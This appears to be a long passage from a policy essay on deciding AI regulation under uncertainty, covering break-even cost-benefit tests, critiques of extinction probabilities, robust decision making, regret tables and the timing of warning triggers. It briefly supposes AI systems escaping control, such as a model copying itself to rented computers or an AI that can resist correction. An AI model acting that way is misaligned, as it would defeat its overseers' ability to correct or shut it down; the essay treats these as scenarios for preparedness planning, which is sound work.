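Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when a policy might backfire, so the analyst has to multiply *p* by *r* within each theory before averaging. Suppose two theories are equally likely. On the first, the risk is 2 per cent and a restriction on AI would halve it. On the second, the risk is 8 per cent, mainly from secret projects, and the restriction would raise it by a quarter by driving more work into hiding. The restriction therefore lowers the risk by one percentage point on the first theory and raises it by two on the second, an average increase of half a point. Multiplying the mean risk of 5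 per cent by the mean reduction of an eighth would instead give a decrease of about 0.6 points.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a related concern in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application. He warns that rules that aim only to remove the worst case may create new risks or give up large benefits.

Choosing among many options causes a third problem. Suppose that ten safety measures each cost $30 billion but are worth only $20 billion. Analysts estimate their benefits without bias, but with a typical error of $10 billion. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $35 billion, so the measure that looks best will usually appear worth buying. A funder should therefore lower the top estimate before acting on it, especially when the estimates are rough. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and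 Thornley describe the same effect among AI developers, where those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy.

### A break-even test

An analyst can also avoid choosing a probability and ask how high it would have to be for a measure to pay. Sunstein (2024), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends this "breakeven analysis" to agencies that cannot quantify a benefit. A measure pays if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means that:

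*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Valuing each life at $13 million, close to the transport department's value for 2023, the deaths of all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Counting only that loss, if a $30 billion measure removes 1 per cent of the risk, its benefit exceeds its cost when the risk is above about 0.07 per cent. If it removes only 0.01 per cent of the risk, the threshold is about 7 per cent.

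| Value of a life | Measure removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (official low) | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| $13 million | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| $14.1 million (official central) | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| $21.5 million (official high) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

The threshold varies by a factor of about three across the official range for the value of a life, but by a factor of 100 across plausible estimates of the measure's effect. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for 2100 were 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for experts. Given these forecasts and a value of $13 million a life, both groups should buy a measure that removes 1 per cent of the risk, only the experts should buy one that removes 0.1 per cent, and neither should buy one that removes 0.01 per cent. Jones's baseline inputs imply that $30 billion would remove about 0.03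 per cent of the risk, which puts the threshold at roughly 2 per cent.

The test therefore shifts the argument from the probability of extinction to how well a measure works. That is progress if researchers can study the measure, for example by testing whether a monitoring system catches AI agents that break their rules. They would still have to judge how much a better monitoring system lowers the risk of extinction. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, adds that the test is most useful when an agency can at least find upper or lower bounds.

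The calculation is easy to get wrong in three ways. First, the probability has to cover the same period as the spending. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists medians for 2050 of only 0.03 per cent for superforecasters and 1.1 per cent for experts. On the superforecasters' figure, even the most effective measure in the table would have to keep working after 2050 to be worth its cost. Second, the probability should be the risk if nobody takes the measure, but a forecaster's figure may already allow for precautions the forecaster expects. Third, measures that each pass the test separately may not all be worth buying. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost.

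### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose using extinction probabilities in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that all three fail for AI.

A forecaster can't rely on past cases, as a car insurer does, because the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster also lacks a theory like the one astronomers use to estimate how often large asteroids strike. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size, but no similar relationship connects small AI accidents to extinction.

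The remaining option is to rely on a forecaster's good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second forecaster would overstate a one in a million risk 10,000-fold, but it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting.

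They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They still see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs.

Their criticism of the evidence is convincing, and the eightfold gap in the 2022 tournament supports it. It is a strong objection to any policy that is worth adopting at a risk of 3 per cent but not at 0.38 per cent, and a much weaker one to a measure that passes the break-even test at every seriously defended estimate. Their own conclusions also go further than their argument allows. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about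 the probability of an unprecedented event. A commenter on the essay made this point and added that policies should also do good if the risk is high.

### What refusing to estimate implies

Governments must decide whether to act even when they have no estimate of the risk. A government that rejects the $30 billion measure, while accepting that it would remove 1 per cent of the risk, behaves as though the risk were below 0.07 per cent. Posner inferred a probability from actual spending in a talk reported by Reason magazine. He put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. He thought the true figure was much higher.

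Posner's calculation assumes that the research would prevent the attack completely. If the research removed only a tenth of the risk, the same spending would imply a probability of 1 in 50,000. Officials may also have rejected a measure because they doubted it would work or had no authority to impose it, so an implied probability may differ from what they believe.

Even so, leaving a number out can have the same effect as entering zero. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, because the estimates were uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) notes that the agency effectively gave those health effects no monetary value in its analysis while deciding to loosen air pollution rules.

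### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the claim that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. If *L* is infinite, the break-even probability is zero.

The economist William Nordhaus raised a similar objection to Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which cast doubt on cost-benefit analysis for extreme risks. According to Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Nordhaus showed that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, but nobody behaves like that. The problem disappears if the loss is finite. At $10 million per life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so avoiding a one in 100 billion chance of losing them all is worth only $800,000.

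The loss becomes vast again if it includes everyone who might ever live. With a trillion future people valued at $13 million each, the threshold for the weakest measure in the table falls from 7 per cent to about 1 in 43,000. Shulman and Thornley argue that this reasoning "overshoots", because it would require governments to impose extreme costs on the living for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They count only people alive today and still conclude that governments should spend much more. Using published estimates, they put an average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1 per cent. Whether a particular AI measure is worth its cost still depends on how well it works.

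Another weakness of truly tiny probabilities is that they can support opposite policies. Econlib (2016) quotes Bailey asking why nobody applies the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilisation. Anyone who claims a one in a billion chance that a restriction on AI saves humanity must also consider an equally small chance that it dooms humanity, as in Ord and colleagues' example of dropping a pencil.

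## Robust decision making applied to AI policy

A break-even test lets a government avoid choosing a probability, but it can assess only one measure at a time. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, compares several policies across many possible futures and looks for one that does reasonably well in most of them. According to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. Planners have used the method for water supply and climate policy. As of October 2026, researchers have proposed applying it to AI and one team has tried part of it, but no full application appears to exist.

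### How the method works

An analysis has four main steps:

1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertain factors they cannot control and the results they care about. They also need a model, usually a computer simulation, of how these affect each other.
2. Analysts run every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
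3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and run them again.

Analysts choose the futures for their variety, so these runs do not estimate the risk as the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation do. If a policy fails in 30 per cent of the futures, that does not mean that it has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

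The revised policy often includes signposts, which are measurable developments that people agree to watch for, each with a planned response. A study of the Colorado River's water supply identified the best set of measures for each of many futures. It put the measures that appeared in most sets first and left the others until events showed which future was arriving.

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. A policy can therefore have low regret in a terrible future if every alternative would have done as badly.

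### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-emission technology. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) uses this study to illustrate robust decision making.

The model simulated businesses that choose between energy technologies and learn from each other's experience. A search program picked 1,611 varied combinations of values for the model's 30 uncertain inputs. Each combination had to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years, but the resulting forecasts of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

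Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, both together, and no action. They built signposts into the policies. The tax rose every year but dropped back to its original level if the world economy slowed too much. The subsidy ended once the technology reached a certain market share, or if it failed to reach a smaller share within a set number of years.

The tax alone did best when climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. In most other futures, the combination did best. The combination had fairly small regret when it was the wrong choice, whereas the tax alone had large regret, so Robalino and Lempert favoured the combination. They then used a computer to search the other uncertain inputs for a plausible future that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

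They also showed which policy was better for each pair of probabilities a reader might assign to high climate damage and to technology spreading slowly. Readers who disagreed about both probabilities could still favour the same policy.

The study relied on a model that could be constrained with historical data. An equivalent model for AI would have to calculate, for example, how a limit on training runs changes the chance of losing control of AI, and analysts would have no historical record to help them rule out bad versions of the model. They can instead run each policy through several rival models, but all of the models could omit the same route to catastrophe.

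### What researchers have tried for AI

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying robust decision making to AI policy. Its authors object that governments mostly rank AI risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest. Britain did this for pandemics. Influenza headed its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

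Mengesha and colleagues instead ask which capabilities a government would need in many different crises. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it and have the legal power to shut those computers down. Officials don't need to estimate how likely this scenario is to check whether anyone has that power.

The team's design has eight scenarios in each of four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each of the eight is a different combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This structure is meant to prevent a lopsided list like the one American emergency planners once used, in which 12 of 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

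The team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the team tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent.

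In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the failure of any one would defeat the response. If each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 54 per cent of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that these findings are provisional. They supplied the ratings themselves, at most two for each capability, and did not use a model to calculate what would happen in any scenario. The pilot therefore lacks the second and third steps of robust decision making, in which a computer simulates the policies and finds combinations of conditions under which they fail.

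In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) had earlier proposed a way to organise signposts across companies and governments. A public authority would keep a register of possible crises. AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Filing the plans in advance would show where two organisations were each relying on the other to act first.

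The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes the missing computer model, which would generate tens of thousands of futures for policy institutes to test their plans against. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The post also warns of common-cause failure, because institutes that are meant to catch mistakes could all fail in the same situations if they use versions of one model.

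RAND's recent work on AI has the same outlook but uses other methods. Girven describes 52 sessions in which policymakers, researchers and business leaders played through one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but 52 sessions cannot cover thousands of combinations of conditions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course the technology takes, and keep its options open.

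### A worked example

An invented example shows how the comparison would work for AI. A government can set no limits on AI development, impose strict limits now, or monitor developers and impose limits if an agreed trigger occurs. The losses in the table are in arbitrary units and include harm from AI and benefits lost through restrictions.

| Policy | Slow and benign | Slow and hazardous | Fast and hazardous | Largest regret |
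|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 40 | 100 | 55 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 22 | 45 | 20 |
| Monitoring with a trigger | 4 | 25 | 60 | 15 |

In the fast and hazardous future, strict limits have the lowest loss, 45. Monitoring has a loss of 60, so its regret is 60 − 45 = 15. Its regrets in the other two futures are 4 and 3. Monitoring isn't the best policy in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. A government that wants to avoid a serious mistake and has no probabilities to work with would choose it.

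Expected value gives a different answer for each set of beliefs about the three futures.

| Probabilities, in the same order | No limits | Strict limits | Monitoring | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 5.2 | 20.7 | 6.8 | No limits |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 32 | 25.6 | 21.5 | Monitoring |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 72 | 35.6 | 43.9 | Strict limits |

People who hold the first set of beliefs and people who hold the third could argue indefinitely about the probabilities. Monitoring is the second choice of both groups, so they might accept it as a compromise.

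### How one more future changes the answer

The trigger might not work, so suppose we add a fourth future in which AI advances quickly and the monitors miss the warning signs. The losses in this future are 100 with no limits, 45 with strict limits and 95 with monitoring. The largest regrets across all four futures become 55, 20 and 50, so strict limits now have the smallest.

The analysis didn't require an estimate of how likely a missed trigger is. Leaving that future out had the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including it changed the decision, even though its true probability could be one in a million. The choice of futures therefore affects the decision as probabilities did before.

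Adding the new future has a more gradual effect on expected value. In the middle set of beliefs, the fast and hazardous future has a probability of 0.2. Even if the monitors miss the trigger in some of those cases, monitoring has the lowest expected loss unless the overall probability of a missed trigger is above about 12 per cent, or more than half of the fast and hazardous cases. This threshold is more useful to a government than knowing only that a trigger could fail, and researchers can study whether the probability of a missed trigger is likely to exceed it.

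Lempert and colleagues usually look for strategies whose regret is small in most futures, rather than minimising the largest regret, so an extreme future has less influence on the choice. They must also decide what counts as "most".

### Does robustness avoid probabilities?

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a rule that advocates of robust decision making often recommend. "Satisficing" means seeking an option that is good enough, not the best. Under this rule, a government chooses the policy that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of futures or of plausible probabilities.

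Their main worry is that measuring a "range" may reintroduce probabilities. Suppose a regret of 10 or less is acceptable. Strict limits and monitoring each pass in two of the original three futures. If the analyst divides the fast and hazardous future into two versions with the same losses, strict limits pass in three out of four and monitoring in only two. Dividing the slow and benign future instead puts monitoring ahead. Counting futures gives the same ranking as treating them all as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption the method is meant to avoid.

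Counting sets of probabilities may not solve the problem. If counting them amounts to saying how likely each set is to be right, an analyst can average the sets into a single estimate and apply expected value as usual. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the evidence may be too poor to support any single probability. In that case the sets are not rival guesses at a correct answer, and counting them does not amount to saying how likely each one is to be right.

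They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Advocates of the method often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures directly, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

Unlike ordinary expected value, robust satisficing measures only whether a result is acceptable. If the highest acceptable loss is 50, a loss of 51 counts the same as a loss of 100. That is a serious drawback when the worst result is extinction and the next worst is an expensive accident.

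### Choosing a policy by approval

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better argument for "good enough" in voting theory. They treat each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. If voters can name only their favourite policy, similar policies split the vote. Suppose 60 per cent prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the subsidy, the majority may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, voters vote for every option they find acceptable, so both versions keep the majority's support.

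In the AI example, a different policy ranks first under each of the three sets of beliefs, which produces a three-way tie. Approval voting breaks the tie, but the winner depends on how much expected loss is acceptable. If a loss of up to 25 is acceptable, monitoring gets two votes and the others get one each. If a loss of up to 40 is acceptable, strict limits get three votes and the others get two each.

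The argument from voting also requires a fixed standard, whereas regret changes with the list of options. Suppose that the government adds a complete halt to AI development, with losses of 60, 50 and 35 in the original three futures. The government would reject the halt, because its largest regret is 60. But the halt has the lowest loss of any policy in the fast and hazardous future, which raises monitoring's largest regret from 15 to 25. The largest regret for strict limits is still 20, so adding the halt changes the government's choice from monitoring to strict limits.

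Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute limit on losses, especially for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to rely on regret alone when evaluating policies on superintelligence. A government would still have to choose the limit, and the example shows how much depends on that choice.

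Two larger objections remain open. Other voting systems might do better than approval voting and might not need a standard of "good enough". Robust satisficing also has no long-term record of leading to better decisions, because the method is recent and the effects of the policies it informs take decades to appear.

### Whether signposts can work in time

Monitoring helps only if someone notices the trigger early enough to act. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments agree on concrete events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI carrying out more than half of AI research.

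A signpost helps only if the time between the trigger and the danger is longer than the time needed to detect the trigger, decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose the trigger is an AI with a one-month time horizon on METR's scale, and serious danger begins at a one-year horizon. If detection takes three months, the decision six and implementation three, the total is 12 months. If the government has already agreed on its response, the decision takes one month and the total falls to seven.

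| Doubling time of the horizon | Time between trigger and danger | Response in 12 months | Response in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 23 months | In time | In time |
| 131 days | 15 months | In time | In time |
| 89 days | 10.5 months | Too late | In time |

At the fastest growth rate, agreeing on the response in advance is decisive. An earlier trigger also helps, but halving its level gains only one doubling time, or about three months at that rate. It will also cause more false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

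The calculation assumes that somebody can see the trigger. METR could not confirm a one-month horizon with its current tasks. The share of research done by AI is visible mainly inside the companies and can change quickly, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and want several indicators tracked in real time. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* adds that where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to react.

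A government can also prepare before the trigger, for example by passing emergency powers and testing shutdown procedures. In the worked example, suppose preparation adds 3 to the loss from monitoring in each of the original three futures and cuts the loss from a missed trigger from 95 to 63. The regrets of monitoring are then 7, 6, 18 and 18. Its largest regret is again lower than the 20 for strict limits, so the revised policy is preferred. The fourth step of robust decision making is meant to produce improvements of this kind.

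The result depends on preparation still working after the government has missed the trigger. If the loss in that future were 70 instead of 63, the regret would be 25 and strict limits would be the better choice. A water company that misses a signpost can still start building a reservoir, though it will face some years of shortage. A government that notices too late that an AI can resist correction may have no effective response left, and only limits imposed before the trigger would have helped.
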